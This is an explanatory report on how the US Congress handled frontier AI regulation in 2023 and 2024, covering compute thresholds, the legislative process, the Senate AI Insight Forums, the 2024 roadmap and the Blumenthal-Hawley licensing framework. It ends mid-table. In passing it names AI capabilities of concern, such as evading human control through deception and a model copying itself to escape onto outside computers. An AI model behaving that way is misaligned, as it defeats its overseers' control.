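# The US Congress and frontier AI in 2023 and 2024

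## What would Congress have had to do to regulate frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment and the companies that train them. In 2023 and 2024 those companies were a handful of mostly American firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The US Congress debated at length whether and how to regulate them. Members held hearings and closed-door forums, published outlines of possible laws and introduced many bills, but Congress enacted no law regulating the developers of frontier models. The federal rules that bound developers came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025.

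The 118th Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025. To regulate frontier AI, it needed a workable test for which models a law would cover, an agency with the power and money to enforce the law, and enough votes to get through a long series of steps, at most of which a bill can fail.

### Which models would a law cover?

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model learns from very broad data, and people can adapt it to many different tasks.) The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. The word "could"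 is important because the group did not think any model of 2023 had such capabilities, and wanted rules that would apply before anyone discovered that one did.

A definition of frontier AI based on what a model can do is awkward to write into a statute. A company needs to know whether the rules apply before it starts training, and nobody had a reliable way to predict what a planned model would be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their own definition was too imprecise for a binding rule. In an appendix, they offered a cruder definition that would cover any foundation model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, for example 10²⁶ FLOP.

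A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, not the speed at which a chip performs them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period. It is rated at 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or ten thousand A100s running at full speed for a year. Real chips fall short of their rated speed, so a real run would need more of them. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that the computing alone would cost nearly $100 million or more.

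A threshold based on training compute would cover companies that can spend $100 million on one training run, and so can afford to comply with some rules, while automatically exempting universities and small firms. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they know before training whether the law will apply to them. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much they used. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ operations as the trigger for its reporting rules, and the European Union's AI Act used 10²⁵ for its stricter tier of duties.

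A compute threshold is still a rough test. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by formula, much as US law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Refinements after the main training run can also make a model more capable while barely changing the count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, although fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1% to the count. Someone could also take an openly released model just below the threshold and train it further.

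Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine, and that tests of those models should then determine what their developers have to do. That seems right, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that lawmakers keep using compute because it offers an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. But the filter works only if the government knows how much compute a model used. When VentureBeat questioned Senate leaders' plans in the summer of 2023, OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4, its leading model. A threshold would have done little without a duty to report compute.

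### From bill to law

Suppose a senator in the 118th Congress wanted every company training a model above 10²⁶ operations to register with the Commerce Department and test the model for dangerous capabilities. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the steps that would have followed.

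She introduces the bill, perhaps after circulating a letter asking colleagues to cosponsor it. The bill receives a number and goes to the committee that handles its main subject. (In the House, the Speaker may refer one bill to several committees at once.) The chair holds most of the power at this stage, because committees receive far more bills than they can work on and the chair picks the few that get any attention. The committee may hold a hearing, but it normally must hold a markup, the meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on them. If a majority then votes to report the bill, it joins a list of bills that the full Senate may take up, though many of them never reach the floor.

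The Senate passes bills by simple majority, but no rule lets a simple majority end debate and get to that vote. Opponents can therefore filibuster a bill by prolonging debate or threatening to. To stop them, supporters need cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree (usually 60 of 100), there can be up to 30 more hours of consideration before the final vote. Supporters may have to do this twice, once to bring the bill up and again to finish it. Unanimous consent avoids these steps, but a single senator can block it. So even a bill with 60 supporters can take days of floor time that the majority leader could spend on something else.

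The House moves faster if the majority's leaders want it to. They can schedule a bill under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Or they can have the Rules Committee, which they effectively control, write special terms for debate, and the bill then needs only a simple majority.

Both chambers then have to agree to the same text, by trading amendments or by sending negotiators to a conference committee. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does. If a bill has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, it expires, however far it got, and its sponsor has to introduce a new one.

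Neither party could have passed a law regulating frontier AI alone in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2024), the House opened with 222 Republicans, 212 Democrats and one vacancy. The Senate had 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and 3 independents who caucused with the Democrats. These numbers barely changed. By December 2024 the House had 220 Republicans, 211 Democrats and four vacancies, and one Democratic senator had become an independent. A Democratic senator whose entire caucus of 51 supported her bill would still have needed nine Republicans to end a filibuster. The bill would then have gone to the House, where Republicans held the speakership and chaired every committee. Under suspension of the rules, with every member voting, it would have needed 290 votes, including at least 78 Republicans even if all 212 Democrats supported it.

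### Frameworks, money and executive orders

Much of what Congress produced on AI in these years took forms other than bills, such as frameworks. A framework is a published outline of what a law should contain. It can shape debate, but Congress can't pass it because it contains no legal text to vote on.

Congress distinguishes laws that give an agency authority to act from laws that give it money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) describes an authorization as any statutory provision that defines the government's authority to act, such as one that creates an agency or gives it a new job. An authorization provides no funds. An appropriation lets an agency spend, usually for a set period. The registration scheme would have needed an authorization so that the Commerce Department could demand the information, and an appropriation to pay people to read it. In theory,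 the authorization comes first. But the separation comes from House and Senate rules rather than the Constitution, so Congress can fund something it never separately authorized, and the agency may spend the money.

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly, but it must rest on the Constitution or existing law and can't create new powers. It can't provide new money either, and Saturno notes that under House rules an executive order by itself is not a valid authorization of appropriations. A later president can cancel an order without Congress, while undoing a statute requires another statute.

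A modest proposal can also pass as part of a larger bill, most often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Senate rules generally allow amendments on unrelated subjects, and AI provisions inside the NDAA need no cloture vote or floor time of their own. A member who opposes them has to get them removed or vote against the defence bill. But the people who negotiate the final text want it to pass, so they have a strong incentive to drop anything that might delay it. This makes the NDAA better suited to studies, pilot programmes and reporting duties than to a new regulator with power over some of the country's richest companies.

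### How AI risk reached the agenda

Congress came to the subject quickly, in about seven months.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gave the general public its first real experience of a large language model.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
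- April 2023: Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, announced that he was working on a framework for AI.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
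- 13 June 2023: Senators held the first of three closed-door briefings on AI.
- 21 June 2023: Schumer presented his SAFE Innovation Framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as the transcript from CSIS (2023) records.

By the middle of June, members had introduced nearly 70 bills that touched on AI, according to Hodge (2023) in *Congress is finally taking AI seriously*. The bills Hodge describes deal with things like AI in political advertisements, parental consent for children's use of chatbots, and keeping autonomous systems away from the launch of nuclear weapons. None of them would have set safety rules for training the most capable models, so a legislator could work on AI bills without having any view on frontier AI.

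Schumer's SAFE framework was just as broad. Akin Gump's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023), a law firm's note, describes it as the product of months of talks with more than 100 stakeholders. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (democratic ones, especially elections) and explainability (whether users can find out why a system gave the answer it did). Security covered job losses as well as foreign adversaries and rogue groups. Schumer put innovation above all four and called it the "north star".

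In his June speech, whose text is in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer said that companies might not adopt safeguards on their own, and certainly not if their competitors were free to skip them. That is an argument for legislation that binds every company, but he named no agency to regulate them and no test for which models to cover. He also left open how much the government should intervene on taxes and spending, if at all. Hodge reports that in April he had spoken of "a new regulatory regime" to prevent potentially catastrophic damage. The June speech emphasized innovation more, and "guarding against doomsday scenarios" was one of ten topics for the AI Insight Forums, the expert meetings he planned for the autumn.

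Good Morning America (2023) pointed out that the framework was not legislative text and that nobody knew how long proposals would take. Schumer warned that "success is not guaranteed". To build support in both parties, he set up a group of four senators to lead the work, with himself and Martin Heinrich for the Democrats and Mike Rounds and Todd Young for the Republicans. He also asked committee chairs to work with the other party. Even with the votes of Rounds and Young, a bill would have needed seven more Republicans to reach the required nine.

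### What would a deep coalition look like?

Politicians of both parties said in 2023 that Congress should act on AI. How much those statements mattered depends on the depth of the coalition behind any particular measure, and four observable signs give a fair idea of that depth.

One aspect of support is breadth, the number of legislators who back a bill. The easiest way to measure this is to count cosponsors, whom sponsors recruit to show that an idea has solid support. But cosponsoring takes little effort, and a member can sign on and then do nothing else to help the bill pass.

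Support from both parties also mattered, because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold and because different parties controlled the House and Senate. A Democrat and a Republican who introduce a bill together show that agreement is possible, but others in their parties may still not support it.

Commitment is harder to fake when legislators have to take a political risk or give something up. They can vote on the record in a markup or on the floor, where opponents may later use the vote against them. Leaders can give a bill floor time, appropriators can provide money, and sponsors can give up something else they want in exchange for passage. These actions are good evidence of commitment, but their absence is weaker evidence against it, since one committee chair can keep a popular bill from ever getting a vote.

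Finally, a bill's supporters have to be persistent. Every unfinished bill dies at the end of its Congress, so they have to introduce it again, replace allies who retired or lost their seats, and keep working on it after news coverage has faded or a president of the other party has taken office.

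## What did the Senate AI Insight Forums do, and what came of them?

Between 13 September and 6 December 2023, Schumer and the other three senators in his working group, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, hosted nine closed meetings on AI, which Schumer called the AI Insight Forums. In May 2024 the four senators drew on them to write a policy roadmap, which left most of the drafting of laws to Senate committees. No senator voted on anything at the forums, so they are better evidence of interest in AI than of support for regulating it.

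### Who was in the room?

The hosts invited every senator and Senate staff but kept out the press and the public. Senators moderated, while the guests answered questions and argued with one another. Schumer set aside six hours for the first forum, at which the senators in the audience could not ask questions. The second took three hours. The fourth had 16 guests and lasted two hours, which left seven and a half minutes for each guest. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is the fullest public account, a running record kept for the news site Tech Policy Press using official statements and interviews with guests.

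| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening discussion | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
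| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

The lists add up to 165 guests, counting twice the few who came twice, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lazzaro (2023) gives the same total in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, an article for Fortune. The senators' own list has 174 names, apparently because it includes colleagues who accompanied guests to the first forum. Nick Clegg, for example, is listed alongside Mark Zuckerberg, his boss at Meta.

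After six forums, Miller counted 44 guests from industry out of 108 (41%), nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Civil society here includes trade unions and think tanks on the left and right, among others. Unions sent 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums. The mix varied a lot between forums. About 60% of the guests at the first were well-known figures from technology companies, including Zuckerberg, Altman and Elon Musk. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum came from unions. Technology companies and defence contractors dominated the national security forum, where only three of the 21 guests represented a union or a civil-liberties group.

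Only the eighth forum was mainly about the risks that a law on frontier AI would address, although guests at the first also mentioned doomsday scenarios. At most of the others, guests discussed topics such as facial recognition, hospital staffing software, faked political advertisements and digital copies of actors.

### A show of hands

After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that he had asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every guest had raised a hand (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023). He took this as a message that Congress had to try to act. He said some companies had promised to adopt safeguards on their own, but others would not, and they would drag the rest down.

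A company that wanted a light national standard and a campaigner who wanted strict limits on facial recognition could both say yes to this question. The guests disagreed about the details. Some wanted a new agency for AI, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. According to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer's first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* (2023), they also debated how open developers should have to be about their systems. The companies made no significant new commitments.

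Guests agreed more easily about money. At the first forum, one said the country needed to put $32 billion into AI innovation. According to the senators' summary, every guest at the second forum agreed that the government should spend at least $8 billion on AI research and development in the 2024 fiscal year, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. These amounts came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that reported to the president and Congress in 2021.

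President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the third and fourth forums. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth, had worried that the order would affect the discussion. She told Miller that it "did not at all", because most of the order was still very general and the guests were making more concrete proposals. That is one guest's impression of one forum, but it is consistent with the senators still gathering ideas when the White House issued the order.

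By late November, Young was saying that the forums had encouraged and "frankly a little surprised" him. He had expected more disagreement over the role of government and over how far to protect workers. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that he had seen no contention between the senators, only between the guests. But the senators had little reason to disagree yet, because they were asking questions rather than choosing between bills.

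### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum's 17 guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, AI researchers who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, came from frontier developers. Another guest, Malo Bourgon, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Two investors, Andrew Ng of AI Fund and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, also attended, as did a robotics executive, a union official and several policy researchers.

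Schumer began by giving each guest thirty seconds or less to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AGI leads to catastrophe, often human extinction. Some guests told Miller that it was "surreal" to hear the term in a Senate meeting.

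Bourgon's answer was somewhere in the double digits, but he didn't think the exact number was useful. He compared the possibilities to a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette (50%, 25% and about 17%), and said any of them would be unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, preferred not to give a number. She put doom from AGI in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven risks, like physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question because people will decide what happens with AI, whereas forecasters can't change the weather. He thought the senators should be asking what to do rather than how likely doom was.

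Some guests answered zero. Russell told Miller that these guests "coincided almost perfectly" with the people who had a financial interest, including those who worked for AI companies or invested in them. He was a bit disappointed by how much people's interests dictated their beliefs, and a little surprised that the senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

If Russell was right about the pattern, it has more than one possible explanation. Money might have influenced what people believed or what they were willing to tell senators, but someone who thinks the risk is zero is also more likely to invest in AI than someone who thinks it is 20%. Russell is a leading advocate of taking the risk seriously, and nobody can check his account against a transcript because the Senate didn't publish one. He did not claim that everyone with a financial interest had answered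 zero. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction risk in May, so it would have been odd if their colleagues had put the risk at zero.

Guests also disagreed about whether AGI was the right thing to worry about. Okezue Bell, the president of Fidutam, told Miller that this was one of the most contentious topics. He was more concerned that existing problems such as discrimination and disinformation would grow into much larger ones, and several guests argued that dealing with near-term harms would help prevent long-term ones. Some also raised the theory that companies like OpenAI were encouraging fear of AI to get rules that would keep competitors out, but attendees said the rest of the room quickly rejected it.

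The second hour was for solutions, though some guests wanted more time for them. Bourgon argued that it's common sense that a system is risky if it can behave in ways its designers didn't intend, and that keeping control of such systems requires a deeper understanding of how they work. Russell thought that only someone who already knew how to control AGI was entitled to be sceptical about the risk, and nobody in the room claimed to know. His view seems too strong, since a person could also doubt that anyone will build AGI soon, but it's a fair reply to a guest who accepts that AGI is coming and still puts the risk at zero.

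The senators wrote in their summary of the forum that guests "varied substantially" in how worried they were about catastrophe. Accomplished people put its likelihood anywhere from zero to double-digit percentages, and a senator deciding whether to regulate frontier AI had no easy way to tell who was right. The guests agreed that more research was needed, including work on standard baselines for assessing risk. The senators recorded no agreement on a licence, a compulsory test or a regulator.

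### How many senators came?

More than 65 senators attended the first forum, including at least 14 Republicans, since the Democratic caucus had only 51 members. If that caucus voted together, it needed nine Republican votes to end a filibuster. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, one of the Republicans who attended, told reporters that she had expected a "nothingburger" but had learned a lot.

The later forums look very different. These are the senators whom Miller names as attending besides the four hosts:

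| Date in 2023 | Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Innovation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 November | Workforce; high impact uses | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| 8 November | Elections; privacy and liability | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 December | Doomsday scenarios | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 December | National security | 4 | 1 | 0 |

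Several of these senators attended more than once. Counting each senator once, Miller names 14 Democrats, one independent (Angus King of Maine, who caucused with the Democrats) and two Republicans. The Republicans were J.D. Vance of Ohio, who attended the innovation forum, and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who attended the national security forum. The two senators who joined the hosts for the doomsday forum, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, were Democrats.

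A journalist's list of who attended a closed meeting is bound to have gaps. The names for 24 October include only senators whom a television reporter saw going in. Miller lists nobody for 1 November, though some senators may have attended. She also combines the two forums of 8 November, and counts senators who may have stayed for only a few minutes. Capps remembered many senators "popping in and out" of the seventh forum, which suggests that more than the five on Miller's list for that day may have attended briefly. He also saw about 80 congressional staffers taking notes. Staff do much of the drafting of bills, and a senator could learn from a forum through them without being there.

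Celebrity probably also explains some of the drop. Senators had rarely been able to see Musk, Zuckerberg and Bill Gates discuss AI in one room, and the later forums had fewer famous guests. Schumer's figures are consistent with Miller's list. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, from May 2024, he said that over 70 senators had attended at least one forum. If more than 65 of them were at the first, the other eight forums drew only a handful of new senators.

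The party difference is harder to explain by gaps in the list, because Miller would have had to miss many Republicans and few Democrats for the two parties to have been equally interested. It looks as if many Republicans were curious about AI in September, but few besides Rounds and Young gave much of their own time to the forums after that. Attendance doesn't show whether a senator supported or opposed a law.

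### What did the roadmap recommend?

On 15 May 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page document they called a roadmap. Like the earlier SAFE Innovation Framework, it was not a bill.

The roadmap's clearest recommendation was that the government should spend "at least $32 billion per year" on AI innovation outside defence as soon as possible, the figure that guests had endorsed at the second forum. The roadmap itself provided no money. The senators asked the Appropriations Committee to work towards this level in the ordinary budget and to draft emergency funding to fill the gap in the meantime. Most of the money would have gone to areas such as research, chips and computing for scientists, but the list also included NIST's work on testing AI and the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce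 Department that tests advanced models.

Frontier AI comes up mainly in a short section on "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They also described three ways to decide which systems the government should regulate. One was based on technical measures, such as training compute or model size, and another on how people used the system. The senators preferred the third, a "risk regime" based on what a system can do. They said it should also protect companies' secrets, leave room for innovation, and adapt as research advances.

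This approach is similar to that of Anderljung and colleagues, and just as hard to write into law. The senators suggested that committees look at "proxy metrics" where tests were inadequate. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but the senators proposed no threshold.

They were just as cautious about compulsory testing. They asked committees to develop an analytical framework for deciding when developers should have to submit models for evaluation before release, but did not recommend such a requirement themselves. Their advice on AGI was similar. They noted that experts had no agreed definition of it, and said committees should define it better, assess its likelihood and dangers, and then develop a policy.

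Two items in the national security section could have led to much stronger rules. The senators asked committees to work out when, if ever, the government should put export controls on powerful AI systems. They also wanted a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, and suggested following the Energy Department's handling of secret nuclear information. A government that can classify an AI system can stop a company from releasing it. But here too the senators asked for a framework and left open whether any system would ever qualify.

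Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, sorted the roadmap's recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. The only new law they listed under safeguarding against AI risks would advance research into managing those risks. They put AGI, export controls and classification under further study. The senators endorsed particular bills elsewhere in the roadmap, such as one to give researchers access to shared computing and data, but named none in the section on AI risks. The roadmap contained no specific rule that a company planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have to follow.

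### Over to the committees

The four senators left the drafting to committees because no single committee has jurisdiction over AI and a working group can't report a bill to the floor. "It's the committees that do the legislating," Schumer told the Senate when he presented the roadmap. He hoped they would pass laws by the end of the year.

This was more modest than what Schumer had promised a few months earlier. At the last forum he had spoken of drafting "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation", and in late November he had said that it would take months rather than years. In May 2024 he told an audience in Washington that the Senate would not wait for one huge plan and that committees would move whatever was ready first. Election deepfakes came first because the presidential election was six months away, and the Rules Committee marked up three bills on AI in elections the day he spoke. Two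 months later, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*, he praised the Commerce and Homeland Security committees for marking up more AI bills.

Moving bills one at a time keeps a dispute over frontier models from holding up an agreement on deepfakes. But a comprehensive bill might have gotten some rules for frontier developers passed along with more popular measures, while a separate bill on frontier AI needed a committee chair who wanted to spend time on it. The four senators had also used up much of the Congress's time. The last forum was in December 2023 and the roadmap came out more than five months later, which left committees less than eight months. Even sympathetic chairs had trouble finding time. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) describes how the Commerce Committee had to reschedule a markup several times.

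There were also early signs of trouble with Republicans. When the roadmap came out, Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024) noted that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had recently criticized the Biden administration for trying to regulate AI too closely. Schumer said he planned to meet Johnson soon to get both chambers working together.

### The shadow report

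Five days after the roadmap, civil-society groups published a reply they called a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Thirteen groups contributed to it, including Friends of the Earth, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC (2024) counted 53 organizations and individual advocates behind it, including itself.

The critics' main complaint was that the senators had promised industry $32 billion of public money without committing to any rules. They argued that the roadmap favored industry because companies had shaped the forums, while the academics, unions and campaigners who attended had little influence. They also accused Schumer of stalling. As majority leader, he decided which bills reached the floor, and he had spent a year on forums and frameworks without bringing any AI bill to a vote there.

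To support its view that industry dominated the forums, the coalition claims that 41% of participants in the nine forums were affiliated with the tech industry. It cites Miller's record, and the figure matches her count of 44 out of 108, but that count covered only the first six forums and included all industry, not just tech. Even by that count, most guests came from outside industry. The first forum is better evidence, since most senators attended it and technology companies supplied well over half of the guests.

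The coalition wanted enforceable laws in eleven areas, including racial justice, immigration, labour, privacy, competition and climate change. None was about catastrophic risks from frontier models. So some of the roadmap's strongest critics wanted binding rules on AI but had quite different priorities from Bengio or Bourgon. There was some overlap, though. Kak and Myers West, the directors of AI Now, wanted rules requiring companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them, which could apply to frontier models as easily as to hiring software.

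Other reactions were friendlier. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported many of the shadow report's goals but called the roadmap an important step towards bipartisan agreement that left key questions open. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, praised the roadmap's balance in *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*. But the coalition was right that the roadmap had few firm proposals for regulation. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, also found only "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

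### Did the closed doors matter?

People objected to the closed format before the forums started. In June 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, and Encode Justice, a youth organization, wrote to Schumer about the private briefings he was arranging for senators. They supported his plan for bipartisan legislation but asked him to release the briefing materials and open future meetings to the public. After the first forum, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who had attended, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws.

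Schumer and his co-hosts thought privacy would make people more honest. They wanted an "unvarnished discussion" between people who seldom talked to each other, in which experts could challenge each other's views. Capps, who attended the seventh forum, thought the privacy helped. He told Lazzaro that the senators who came were there to learn, and that with no cameras in the room, nobody was trying to produce a partisan moment for television. Other guests found the forums useful but wondered where they were leading. Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University told Axios in December 2023 that it was hard to tell from the senators' questions what they ultimately wanted to do. Laura MacCleery of the civil-rights group UnidosUS, also interviewed by Axios that month, was disappointed that the forums hadn't "come to much more than conversation".

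Three years later, on 30 November 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) urged the next majority leader to hold public hearings early in the new Congress and set a clear timetable for legislation. Democrats were about to retake the Senate after the midterms. Hickok and Rotenberg both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which sent the 2023 letter. They argue that the closed forums contributed to the failure of AI legislation because, without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. They point out that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with terrorism and national security, held public hearings.

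They have a good case that the public should be able to see how senators form their views. The guests' written statements are available, but there is no transcript to show what senators asked or how companies answered. It's less clear that secrecy kept Congress from passing a law. Senate committees were holding public hearings on AI at the same time, including three in the week of the first forum. One of these was before the Judiciary subcommittee of Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who were working on their own proposal for regulating AI. Congress didn't enact that either, so public hearings were clearly not enough to produce a law.

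The closed format may have done more harm by letting senators take part without committing to anything in public. Young and Capps came away impressed by how little the senators disagreed, but the forums never tested that agreement. If open meetings in 2023 had required Republicans who disliked the idea of regulation to explain their objections, the hosts might have learned much earlier which proposals could get 60 votes.

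In a speech on 10 December 2024, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), Schumer blamed Republicans for ending negotiations on AI bills. He told the Senate that members of both parties had reached significant compromises. He and Johnson had agreed that committees should try to finish legislation by the end of the year. After Republicans won the presidency and control of the next Senate in November, Schumer said, Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" from the negotiations and abandoned more than a year of work.

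In the same speech he thanked Young and Rounds, described many other Republicans as just as committed as he was, and blamed only a "handful" for blocking progress. Axios also attributes the failure of several AI measures at the end of 2024 to a few Republican hold-outs. It names only Ted Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee and saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. The measures had to be attached to must-pass legislation, and a few determined opponents were enough to keep them out.

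Schumer is probably right that Republican opposition stopped a deal in the last weeks of the Congress. But the elections can't explain the lack of a deal in the eleven months between the last forum and November 2024, because he was majority leader throughout and controlled the Senate's schedule. By waiting until after the elections, he also gave Republicans a good reason to refuse, since they would have more power in January. He didn't tell the Senate what the compromises contained, beyond support for innovation and safeguards "so that the worst could not happen". They may not have included any rules for frontier developers.

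## What would the Blumenthal-Hawley framework have required, and why did it not become law?

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which held six hearings on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. In September 2023, shortly before the third hearing, they published a framework for licensing the developers of models like GPT-4. It was only about 500 words long and left most of the hard decisions for later. The two senators seem never to have turned the licensing scheme into a bill. They did introduce a very short bill on AI liability, but a single senator blocked it on the Senate floor.

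### Altman asks for a licence

The witnesses at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing the AI industry. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records that Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities".

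Lindsey Graham, the Judiciary Committee's senior Republican, liked the idea. He pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted a similar agency for AI that could grant and revoke licences, since a company that could lose its business would have a reason to be careful. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery thought existing regulators could handle most of the problems, although she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence.

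John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted audits by independent experts and a set of safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Marcus preferred a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires before a new drug can be sold. He also wanted more money for safety research and an agency to monitor models after release and recall them if necessary. Kennedy called the safety review "a good one", though he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

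Dick Durbin, the committee's Democratic chair, couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham and three Democrats, Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

It's less clear what Altman had offered. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, he told her he wanted one for the far more powerful systems that might come on the way to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. But he had just told Graham that the tools OpenAI was creating should need a licence. Nobody who had questioned him by then had made him say whether he would accept a licence for GPT-4.

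Many senators were also thinking about harms quite different from those that would justify a nuclear-style regulator. Hawley asked about manipulation of voters and about AI systems that learn exactly what holds a person's attention. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Job losses were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman hadn't said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he didn't describe any.

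### Who did the senators hear from?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, which produced about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Her list shows whom the subcommittee invited:

| Hearing | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
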